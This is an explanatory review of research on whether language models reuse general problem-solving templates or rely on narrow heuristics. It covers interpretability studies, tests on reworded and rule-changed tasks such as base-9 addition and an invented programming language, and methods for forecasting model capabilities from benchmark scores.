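Christensen and colleagues argue that shared parts let a model represent the same information in fewer dimensions, which are independent directions in its activations. Suppose a computation needs *a* dimensions and each of *K* languages needs another *b*. A model that represents the computation separately for each language uses *K*(*a* + *b*) dimensions, while a model that represents it once uses *a* + *Kb*. With *a* = 10, *b* = 5 and *K* = 20, the totals are 300 and 110.

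The saving is (K − 1)a, so it grows with the number of languages. But as with description length, training may not find the more compact solution.

To see whether it does, the researchers generated data from three artificial functions and eight artificial languages. The function determined the pattern of symbols. For example, one function produced two random digits from 0 to 2 and then usually their sum modulo 3, so 2 and 2 were usually followed by 1. The language determined which tokens represented the symbols. Eight times out of ten, it used tokens shared by all the languages, and otherwise it used its own. The sequences also contained runs of blank tokens, which carried no information about the task and later served as the suffix.

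The researchers trained two kinds of transformer to predict the next token. In one, each layer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it. The other had dense attention, which reaches the whole sequence. Both predicted almost as well as possible, with excess errors of 0.00076 and 0.00084 nats (units of natural logarithm), respectively. But the transformer with limited attention passed the composition test in 99% of trials, while the one with dense attention passed in only 9%.

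The second model may still have had shared parts, because the researchers tested for them only at the suffix. When they gave it a normal prompt for the target task and then blocked attention to the description, it passed 8% of the time. This model could always look back at the description, so it didn't need to carry information about the task forward. The model with limited attention had to do so before the description went out of reach.

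The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the model with limited attention also had twice as many layers. The first model shows that next-token prediction can produce reusable parts, but the researchers accept that this doesn't establish why large language models have them.

### Planning puzzles with renamed actions

Programming languages are designed to express the same computations, so they may be an unusually favourable case. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for shared representations in planning puzzles whose terms had been replaced with unrelated words. In Blocksworld, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions, such as picking up a block or stacking it on another. In the renamed version, "pick up" might become "attack", but the rules stay the same.

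The researchers studied QwQ-32B, a Qwen model that writes very long chains of thought. It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the main set of new names. They gave it 300 puzzles in each of 15 sets of names and averaged its activations for each action at different points in the solution. They then subtracted the average over all four actions to remove what the actions had in common.

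As QwQ worked, its activations for the same action, such as picking up a block, became more alike across the different names for that action. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. QwQ's base model showed much the same change when it read QwQ's solutions. Reasoning training may therefore help by making a model write enough text for the change to happen, rather than by creating the ability to adapt.

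To test whether the model uses these representations, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from late in successful solutions and added them early in the model's attempts at other puzzles. From about layer 20 onwards, representations averaged over all the sets of names helped more than those from the same set of names, and both helped more than random vectors. In earlier layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

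The effects were small. Accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names, but by less on average. Subtracting the representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. When the researchers replaced each action's activations with that action's average over all the sets of names, the model did better than when they used the wrong averages. But it still did reasonably well when they gave every action the same vector, so it must also get information about the actions from elsewhere in the text.

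It is unclear whether QwQ built a new model of each puzzle or gradually recognised an old one. Its representations of the renamed actions became similar to those it formed while solving ordinary Blocksworld, but this would also happen if it were filling in a stored template. When the names were one particular set of random strings, it explicitly identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 with the other sets of names. Because its written solutions never mentioned Blocksworld in those other cases, the researchers think it worked out the rules, but a model could use a stored template without naming it.

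### A signal that appears in many reasoning tasks

Blocksworld is only one kind of problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, object tracking and film recommendation, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. For each question, they took activations from points along the model's chain of thought and inserted them into a prompt that asked for only the answer. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

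They trained a probe on each task to distinguish recovering states from failed ones, then tested it on each of the other 24 tasks. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for a guess. The probes did better than chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of training and test tasks. On its own task, a probe averaged 0.84 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. Between tasks of different reasoning types, the averages fell to 0.65 and 0.62, so the shared signal is widespread but weak. In the Llama model, it was weakest between arithmetic and other tasks.

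A probe can succeed without finding a shared procedure. For example, it may detect how close a chain of thought is to an answer, whatever method the model is using. Morrison and colleagues had the same problem in their small networks.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the activations. For each question, they calculated a direction from its recovering and failed activations, then turned the final activations of the answer-only prompt towards it. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in the Llama model and from 52% to 86% in the Qwen model. They needed the correct answers to calculate the directions, so the method isn't a practical way to improve a model, but the results show that the directions can change what the model does.

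They then averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. If the directions contained a procedure common to the task, averaging should have kept it while removing the details of each question. But the average direction left accuracy at 46% in the Llama model and 50% in the Qwen model, even on the questions used to compute it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the individual question. A shared procedure is still possible, since inducing it might require changes at several layers or positions. But the interventions make one look less likely than the probes alone would have.

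### Components shared between tasks

Researchers also look for reuse by comparing circuits, the sets of components a model relies on for particular tasks. In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits for a task that asks who receives something in a sentence and a task about the colours of objects. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), their interventions provided evidence that the two tasks share some computational steps.

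Overlap between circuits is weaker evidence than it may seem, because circuits for unrelated tasks overlap too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, circuits found with one search method had an average overlap of 0.56 between tasks, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

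Much of the overlap came from MLP layers that the models seem to need for almost everything. In one Llama model, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared also had general-purpose roles. The circuits that the two search methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between the circuits that the first method found for different tasks.

Circuits were much more specific to their tasks when the units were individual neurons. Disabling a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than disabling another task's neurons, and only the circuits of closely related tasks overlapped. But the neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were important for at least half of the task's examples. The larger units may therefore be too coarse to isolate a procedure, and single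 neurons too fine.

Even a component that two tasks share may have a different function in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that when the task changes, the same attention head can respond to different facts or affect later components differently. Shared components may also be involved only in producing the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tested whether heads that mattered for a symbolic task also mattered for a task in ordinary language, and found partial reuse. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads could have been combining evidence in the same way or just producing the same kind of answer.

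Testing whether an intervention from one task works on another gives better evidence of reuse than overlap does. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for the heads behind a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt, and repeated the search for different relations between words. The sets of heads were not identical, but the searches repeatedly found a common component that transferred between groups of relations with different meanings. However, the model is reusing a tendency to follow its context, which is much simpler than a method for solving problems.

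## What do failures on reworded and rule-changed problems show?

People who doubt that language models have general templates often point to problems that a model solves in one version and fails in another. The argument runs:

1. A solver with a general template ignores content that doesn't affect the solution.
2. Language models' answers change when such content changes.
3. Therefore, language models lack general templates.

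The first step assumes too much. A rate template may treat kilometres and litres alike, but the solver still has to notice that the template applies, put the right details in its slots and carry out the procedure, and new content can disrupt any of these. In the fortress experiments, for example, many people had a usable solution but didn't notice that it applied. Whether the second step holds depends on which content the tests change, and many tests also change something that matters to the solution.

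### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the general method the same. One task was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the next number is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 is written 10, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, is also written 10, so the answer is 100. Another task used "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

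Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well under the changed rules as under the usual ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. The researchers concluded that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on narrow procedures.

They also tested the models' comprehension of the new rules, for example by asking which number follows another in base 9. But a model that correctly answers that 20 follows 18 may still write a 9 in the middle of a sum. Column addition combines a general routine with memorised facts about pairs of digits. The routine works in any base, but some of the facts, such as "7 + 2 is written 9", are wrong in base 9. An adult who learned addition in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, despite knowing the general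 method.

### School problems with new details

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, changes the details of school math problems but not the rules. It turns 100 problems from a public collection, GSM8K, into forms with blanks for the names and numbers. For example, "Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. How old is Jung?" might become "Tom is 31 and Maria is 5 years older. How old is Maria?"

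Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, ran this test on several small open models, filling in the blanks 50 times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, given eight worked examples, scored 95% on the original problems and an average of 87.7% on the new versions. The standard deviation between rounds was 2.3 points, so its score on the originals was more than three standard deviations above its average on the new versions. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, fell from 38% to 34%, only a little over one standard deviation.

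The larger drop could have causes other than a narrow template. Gao and colleagues suggest that the original problems may have leaked into the training data. If so, the model remembered some answers, and 87.7% is the better measure of its ability. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

A second test, GSM-Plus, separates several kinds of change. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the same two models before and after two kinds of further training.

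| Model and method | Original | New numbers | Reworded | Distracting fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, worked examples | 42.4 | 34.8 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 30.9 | 40.8 | 15.2 |
| After AbstRaL training | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 36.5 |
| 7 billion weights, worked examples | 91.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
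| After AbstRaL training | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

Rewording made almost no difference to accuracy with worked examples, so some irrelevant content doesn't affect these models. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, but some of those changes, such as 16 to 1,600 and 2 to 2.5, would matter to anyone doing the sum. The best evidence for the second step of the argument is that adding a fact that was on topic but useless, such as the age of Li's brother, lowered accuracy by 15.5 points for the larger model and 19.7 for the smaller one. The models may have the right relation but put the wrong fact in one of its slots.

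### Training a model to write the abstraction

AbstRaL is a training method meant to reduce these failures. A separate model first replaces the numbers in a question with symbols, so that 12 and 2 become in0 and in1. The model being trained then writes a solution in symbols, ending with a relation such as out0 = in0 + in1. An equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

The model first imitates solutions in this form and then practises by reinforcement learning. One reward depends on whether the relation leads to the right answer. Another depends on how close the relation is to the correct one:

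reward = maximum × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer relation).

If the model writes out0 = in0 − in1 instead of out0 = in0 + in1, one of the five symbols is wrong, so the model gets 80% of the maximum reward. Without this second reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the new versions of GSM-Symbolic fell from 90.2% to 83.2%.

After AbstRaL training, changing the numbers in a problem barely affected either model's accuracy. The equation solver wasn't the main reason, because accuracy fell by a point or less on most tests when the models did every step themselves. The models' ability to ignore distracting facts depended on the layout of the solutions, which list the sub-questions first and quote the facts needed for each step. Training without this layout lowered the larger model's score on problems with a distracting fact from 82.3% to 66.8%. Some of the original failures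 may therefore have come from choosing the wrong facts, which planning can correct, and not from a missing relation.

The larger model, though, did nearly as well on problems with distracting facts after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same school problems, scoring 81.5%. With AbstRaL, its score dropped less when those facts were added, partly because it scored lower on the original problems.

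The training also transferred unevenly. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the larger model's score rose from 43.7% to 54.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to only 46.0%, so the abstract format seems to have contributed. On a broad test of school and university subjects, most scores changed by less than a point.

### The same grid rule at another size

Some studies train a model on a rule and then change only the setting. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) did this with coloured-grid puzzles in more than 1,000 runs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. One rule joins separate coloured bars into a vertical stack. A program for each rule generates as many puzzles as the researchers need, with different colours, positions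 and sizes.

They trained three models on 123 rules, using either small grids (up to 15 by 15 cells) or large ones (over 16 by 16), and tested each model on new puzzles of both sizes. The table gives the percentage of grids that were entirely correct.

| Model | Small to small | Small to large | Large to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
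| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

Large grids give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, it will complete about 90% of 100-cell grids but only 67% of 400-cell grids. This can't fully explain the failures on large grids, because Qwen3-1.7B solved 65% of the large puzzles after training on large grids and 24.3% after training on small ones. Most of what it learned from small grids was evidently tied to their size or to their shorter descriptions.

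Qwen3-1.7B also performed unevenly, doing well on roughly 50 of 191 rules and scoring near zero on many others. This resembles the isolated points of competence that Ruthenis describes. Training on 193 rules instead of 60 raised its average score on a fixed set of 50 rules from 39.3% to 51.6%, but scores improved on only some rules.

The form of the answer also affects accuracy. Nishat and colleagues trained models to write a short program for the rule instead of the finished grid, and a computer then ran the program. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 33.7% to 59.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Some failures to produce a grid may therefore have come from errors in carrying out the rule. The researchers say their results don't establish a lack of abstract reasoning, since exact scores can't show what a model computes internally.

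None of the three models scored above 3.5% on the original ARC puzzles, although much larger models now do far better. The experiments used one model of each type and didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so they are weak evidence about language models in general.

### Programs in an unseen language

In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested larger models with PyLang, an invented programming language that looks like JavaScript but has no for loops and almost no built-in functions. Python's int("472") turns text into a number, but in PyLang the programmer has to write a loop that goes through the characters and builds the number digit by digit.

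The researchers gave models 352 programming problems, with the full code of the PyLang interpreter in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of the problems in Python and, at best, 58.0% in PyLang. It solved 112 problems only in Python and 8 only in PyLang. GPT 5.4 solved 51.1% in PyLang.

To find out whether the models had chosen the wrong method or implemented it badly, the researchers had another language model compare the two programs for each problem. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50 pairs. Sonnet 4.5 used the same algorithm in Python and PyLang for 79% of problems, close to the 80% for Python and Java. It solved 112 problems in Python but not in PyLang. The researchers attributed 75% of these failures to faulty implementation in PyLang and 16% to a different algorithm, and left the rest unclassified.

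The prompts provide more direct evidence. Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.5% of the problems when given only the interpreter's code. Short samples of PyLang code raised this to 40.3%, and adding a rule about how to index lists raised it to 58.0%. The additions showed the model how to read input or store a grid but not how to solve any of the problems, so it must already have had suitable algorithms for many of the problems it had failed.

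Part of the remaining gap may come from longer programs. If a model writes each step correctly 99% of the time, a 20-step program works about 82% of the time and a 60-step program about 55%. But even on problems that needed few built-in functions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28 points lower in PyLang, so unfamiliar syntax probably makes each step less reliable too.

This explanation fits the smaller models less well. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of three Qwen3 models on 2,250 problems in Python or PyLang. The largest, with 32 billion weights, solved 63.6% of the test problems in Python and 47.2% in PyLang. Few of its PyLang programs had syntax errors. Of the failures that counted towards the gap, 48% involved a different algorithm and 40% were implementation errors. For the 8-billion-weight model, the figures were 58% and 27%. A different algorithm doesn't always mean the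 model lacks the template, because a method that is convenient in Python may be awkward in a language that can't sort a list.

The researchers also found that the PyLang and Python copies of the 8-billion-weight model had nearly identical activation patterns, and took this as a sign that the copies solve problems in similar ways. The copies started from the same weights and trained on the same problems, so the similarity is weak evidence for a shared procedure. Christensen and colleagues tested for a shared procedure more directly by moving parts of a program between familiar languages.

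Newer models make different mistakes. Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, failed 146 problems in PyLang that it solved in Python, 61 of them because it used a kind of list indexing that PyLang doesn't allow. Sonnet 4.5 made that mistake on only 21 problems, but it still failed 112 in total because other errors became more common. A test result from one model can therefore go out of date quickly, even if the general weakness remains.

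Stranger languages seem to cause larger drops. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in five deliberately odd programming languages, including Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, models that score 85% to 95% on standard programming tests scored 0% to 11% on equivalent problems in these languages. Most human programmers would struggle with these languages too, so the scores alone can't show that models lack general programming methods.

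### Proofs in a minimal notation

A written proof can show where the reasoning went wrong as well as whether the conclusion is right. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write, check and complete proofs. The main notation is a minimal logical language that can be explained in a short prompt. Its symbols have no meaning outside the problem, so memorised facts give a model little help. A program checks each proof, ignoring small slips in notation, and finds the first serious error.

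Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the leading models often had surprisingly good proof strategies even when they carried them out unreliably. Some errors were slips in notation, but models also often wrote a faulty inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. An example of such an inference would be concluding that P is true from "if P then Q" and "Q".

A model that rejects the inference in isolation has some means of detecting the error, so its failure in the proof doesn't show that it lacks the rule. It might not apply the rule while writing a long argument. Or it might use one procedure to judge inferences and another to write them, in which case its template for checking doesn't extend to writing.

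Language models differ widely in how well they do on this benchmark. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, although the three are within four points of one another on MATH-500. On a harder task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its o4-mini scored 6%. Some tasks are still too hard for every model, particularly those that require keeping track of many combinations.

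### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

Even correct answers may come from narrow patterns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four models, including Llama 3 8B, as the models answered arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

To find the important neurons, which are individual numbers inside the MLP layers, the researchers replaced each one with its value from other sums and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers in the sum, which the researchers call a heuristic.

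One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the possible answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but it raises the scores of 157 and 171 equally. Several such neurons could together produce an exact answer. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised the scores of numbers from 155 to 165, all three would support 158, while only two would support 168 or 160. The number 158 would then get the highest score without any neuron carrying out the subtraction method that children learn at school.

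To test whether the heuristics cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The effect was only partial because several heuristics support each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, it had no fewer relevant heuristics than usual, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

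This is strong evidence against a single subtraction procedure in these models, but the heuristics are more general than a list of memorised answers. One neuron can contribute to every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and there are about 26,000 of these using whole numbers up to 1,000.

The finding also has a narrow scope. The four models, all from 2024 or earlier, read numbers up to at least several hundred as single tokens, which hides the individual digits used in column arithmetic. The researchers note that models that read each digit as a separate token might work differently. A model that writes out its working could also follow a general column method and use heuristics only for each small sum within it.

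### When heuristics add up to a method

The LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that everything a neural network does is a combination of heuristics, which the post defines as simple, local functions learned from training data. On this view, a network generalises by combining heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training, and search and planning can also consist of heuristics.

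The main objection, which the post acknowledges, is that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation. One commenter compared heuristics to logic gates, which are individually simple but can form a computer that nobody can understand by looking at the gates. The commenter suggested limits that would make the idea testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below.

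One experiment tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns "stay" into "fgnl", is by far the most common in online text, so a model that had memorised common cases should do best on it. A model that moves letters one place at a time should instead do best on small shifts, which require fewer steps. GPT-4 did unusually well at 13, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones.

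A commenter took the second result as evidence of a general but unreliable method. The post's author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter one place and a limited ability to repeat it. These descriptions may be compatible. If the model uses the same one-place step for every shift, it has a reusable part that combines with itself, which meets much of the working definition of a template.

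A collection of heuristics becomes a general method when the same few heuristics can handle cases of any size. If each neuron covers 31 possible results, about 32 neurons can cover the results from 0 to 1,000, but covering the results up to a million would take about 32,000. Column addition needs only the 100 pairs of digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, another LessWrong post, argues that gradient descent favours fragmented heuristics because each update improves performance on the current examples, even if a more general solution would work better later. It adds that much of what people learn in a lifetime looks similarly fragmented. If so, finding heuristics in a model doesn't by itself distinguish the model from a person.

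### An experiment to separate the explanations

A model may fail on a changed problem because it has no general template, has one but doesn't select it, or selects the right one but makes mistakes applying it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model different kinds of help with the same problem.

Base-9 addition would be a suitable task. One group of prompts would contain only the addition problem, and a second would add a hint to use column addition. A third would let the model ask a calculator for the base-9 sum of any two digits, but the model would still have to line up the columns and carry. A fourth would provide both the hint and the calculator. The hint has to name the method without explaining it, so that it helps only a model that already knows it.

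| Explanation | Effect of the hint | Effect of the digit calculator |
|---|---|---|
| No general method | Little | Little |
| Method present but not selected | Large | Little without the hint |
| Method selected but badly executed | Little | Large |

If only the fourth group of prompts worked, the model would have trouble with both selection and execution. The sums should be too long for heuristics that cover only particular ranges, and the researchers should include base-10 sums of the same length to measure how many errors come from length alone. They should also give the same problems to people and to several generations of models. If people's accuracy dropped as much as a model's when the base changed, and recovered with the same help, the drop would not be a reason to think the model lacks a general method.

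## Can general templates be used to predict what models will be able to do?

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether next year's models will be able to prepare a company's tax return. If models have only specific templates, the answer depends on how much of their training data deals with tax returns of that kind. High scores in mathematics and law would be little help, and it would be more useful to find out whether AI companies are buying worked tax returns to train on. If models also have general templates, scores on other tasks are informative, provided that those tasks use the same procedures, such as applying a rule and then checking its exceptions. A model that could build a new representation of each problem might succeed even with tax rules too new to be in its training data.

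Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others, and many forecasts rely on this pattern rather than on procedures.

### One factor from many scores

In this invented example, four models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Law | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

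The average score on each test is 50. Subtracting 50 from each of the twelve scores, squaring the results and adding them up gives 6,800, a measure of how much the scores vary. Repeating the calculation with every score replaced by the model's own average, so that model A gets 20 on everything, gives 6,000. One number per model therefore accounts for 6,000/6,800, or 88%, of the variation. In the remaining variation, A and D are better at mathematics than at code, while B and C are better at code.

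Principal component analysis applies the same idea to real scores. It weights each test so that the weighted total accounts for as much of the variation as possible. In this example, equal weights work best.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied this method to about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. One component accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers could therefore use weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on more complicated tasks. Those models are now old, but *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from an analysis of about 5,000 models, in which one factor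 explained 79% of the variation across six benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If D were 150 and a were 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 167 would score about 85%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 167.

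In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI's Greg Burnham examined the variation in benchmark scores that the main factor doesn't explain. The largest remaining pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models did better on agent tasks, and worse on mathematics and tests with images, than their overall level would predict. This could simply reflect what Anthropic chose to train for.

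### Why correlated scores don't show shared templates

Suppose one model's training data teaches it 100 separate patterns each for mathematics, code and law, and another model's data teaches it 300 for each. No pattern works in more than one subject, but the second model does better in all three. Across a few dozen models of different sizes, scores in the three subjects would be almost perfectly correlated, and one factor would explain nearly all the variation. Larger models usually see more data on everything, so both views of templates predict this correlation.

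Psychologists had the same argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on a different sample of many small, independent abilities.

Researchers also can't use comparisons between models to predict how training will change one model. The same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on several tests, which a single capability number wouldn't have predicted. To separate shared templates from shared growth, researchers would have to run a transfer experiment, with the usual controls, that holds model size and total data constant and changes only the mixture, for example by replacing some ordinary text with legal text.

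The main factor can be useful for forecasting even if we can't explain it. As long as companies improve their models in every subject at once, a model that scores high in mathematics will probably also do well in law. If a company began to spend most of its effort on one subject, forecasts based on the old correlation would overestimate its model's scores in the others.

### Predicting from what a task demands

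Forecasters can also predict a model's performance from what a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, introduced ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or attention to detail. A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. The researchers estimated each tested model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A classifier trained on the question ratings predicted whether a model would answer a new question correctly. On questions from unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, it did better than classifiers that used the question's text.

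The success of these predictions shows that a description of a task can be more useful for forecasting than its subject or wording. It isn't direct evidence for general templates, because two questions can both require a lot of logical reasoning but share no method.

SkillEval divides tasks more finely. Arda and colleagues used the results of 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question needs, and a program grouped the lists into 100 skills, such as using the quadratic formula. A neural network then estimated each model's mastery of each skill. Human annotators checked a sample of the skill labels and accepted 84% of them.

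These profiles support some predictions from one skill to another. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. But of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules, only 52 had mastered dice rolls. When the researchers looked for such links separately in five model families, any two families shared only 9% to 31% of their links. A link found in Llama models may therefore not help predict what a Qwen model can do.

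The profiles also contained little information beyond ordinary scores. Arda and colleagues correlated the estimated mastery of each skill with accuracy on new questions, controlling for the model's overall accuracy. The average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels within each benchmark. It fell to 0.02 when they controlled for accuracy on each of 38 kinds of task. If skills that cut across tasks strongly affected the results, more of the correlation should have remained.

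The hardest test was predicting results on benchmarks the system had never seen. The researchers trained it on mathematics, science and a varied set of reasoning tasks, and held out MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about stories, and IFEval, the instruction-following test. For each question, the system chose the model it predicted was most likely to answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

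| Held-out benchmark | Random model | Strongest model in training | Model chosen by SkillEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 41.5 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| IFEval | 43.7 | 73.1 | 41.0 |

On MuSR, SkillEval did only as well as always choosing the strongest model, and on IFEval it did worse than choosing at random. Part of the reason is that 14 of the 62 skills in IFEval had no training questions, but those skills appeared in only 23% of its questions. For most of the other questions, the skills had familiar names and the predictions still failed. Giving a skill the same name in two tasks doesn't guarantee that models solve them in the same way.

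### Ruthenis's forecasts and the record

Ruthenis also published forecasts to accompany the argument for specific templates on 5 March 2025. He gave his overall picture about an 80% chance of being right and expected the alternatives to look much less likely by the end of that year.

One of Ruthenis's forecasts was about FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. He mostly expected models to beat it by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it could take years. The 2025 date was too early, since OpenAI reported that December that GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers. The best model had scored about 5% on a harder fourth tier when Epoch AI introduced it in July. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this tier and that Epoch AI declared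 it saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the leading models. That score is on a corrected set of problems, released in an update that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) says dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to be a smaller improvement over GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 was over GPT-4, and expected improvements to remain slight through GPT-6. He was right that GPT-5 would be a combination of models and not just a much larger GPT-4. But progress on Epoch AI's index has sped up. Scores rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ruthenis had said in advance that later models would make meaningless jumps on benchmarks, so a benchmark index can't refute him. His forecast was also about ever larger pretraining runs, whereas part of these models' progress came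 from reasoning training.

Of Ruthenis's predictions, the one about long tasks conflicts most clearly with the record. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, another participant expected developers to double the number and average length of their training problems every six months, so that models would gradually learn to handle longer tasks. Ruthenis predicted this would somehow fail beyond a certain length. He expected training to only slightly extend the length of task a model could handle, at steeply rising cost, because the model would never learn the compact procedure that would let it continue indefinitely.

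METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out just before Ruthenis's post, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 13 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't use them to detect a limit at, say, 50 hours.

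Other forecasters also underestimated this growth. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose author now works at METR, published forecasts for software engineering in mid-January 2026. Within weeks, these forecasts seemed much too conservative.

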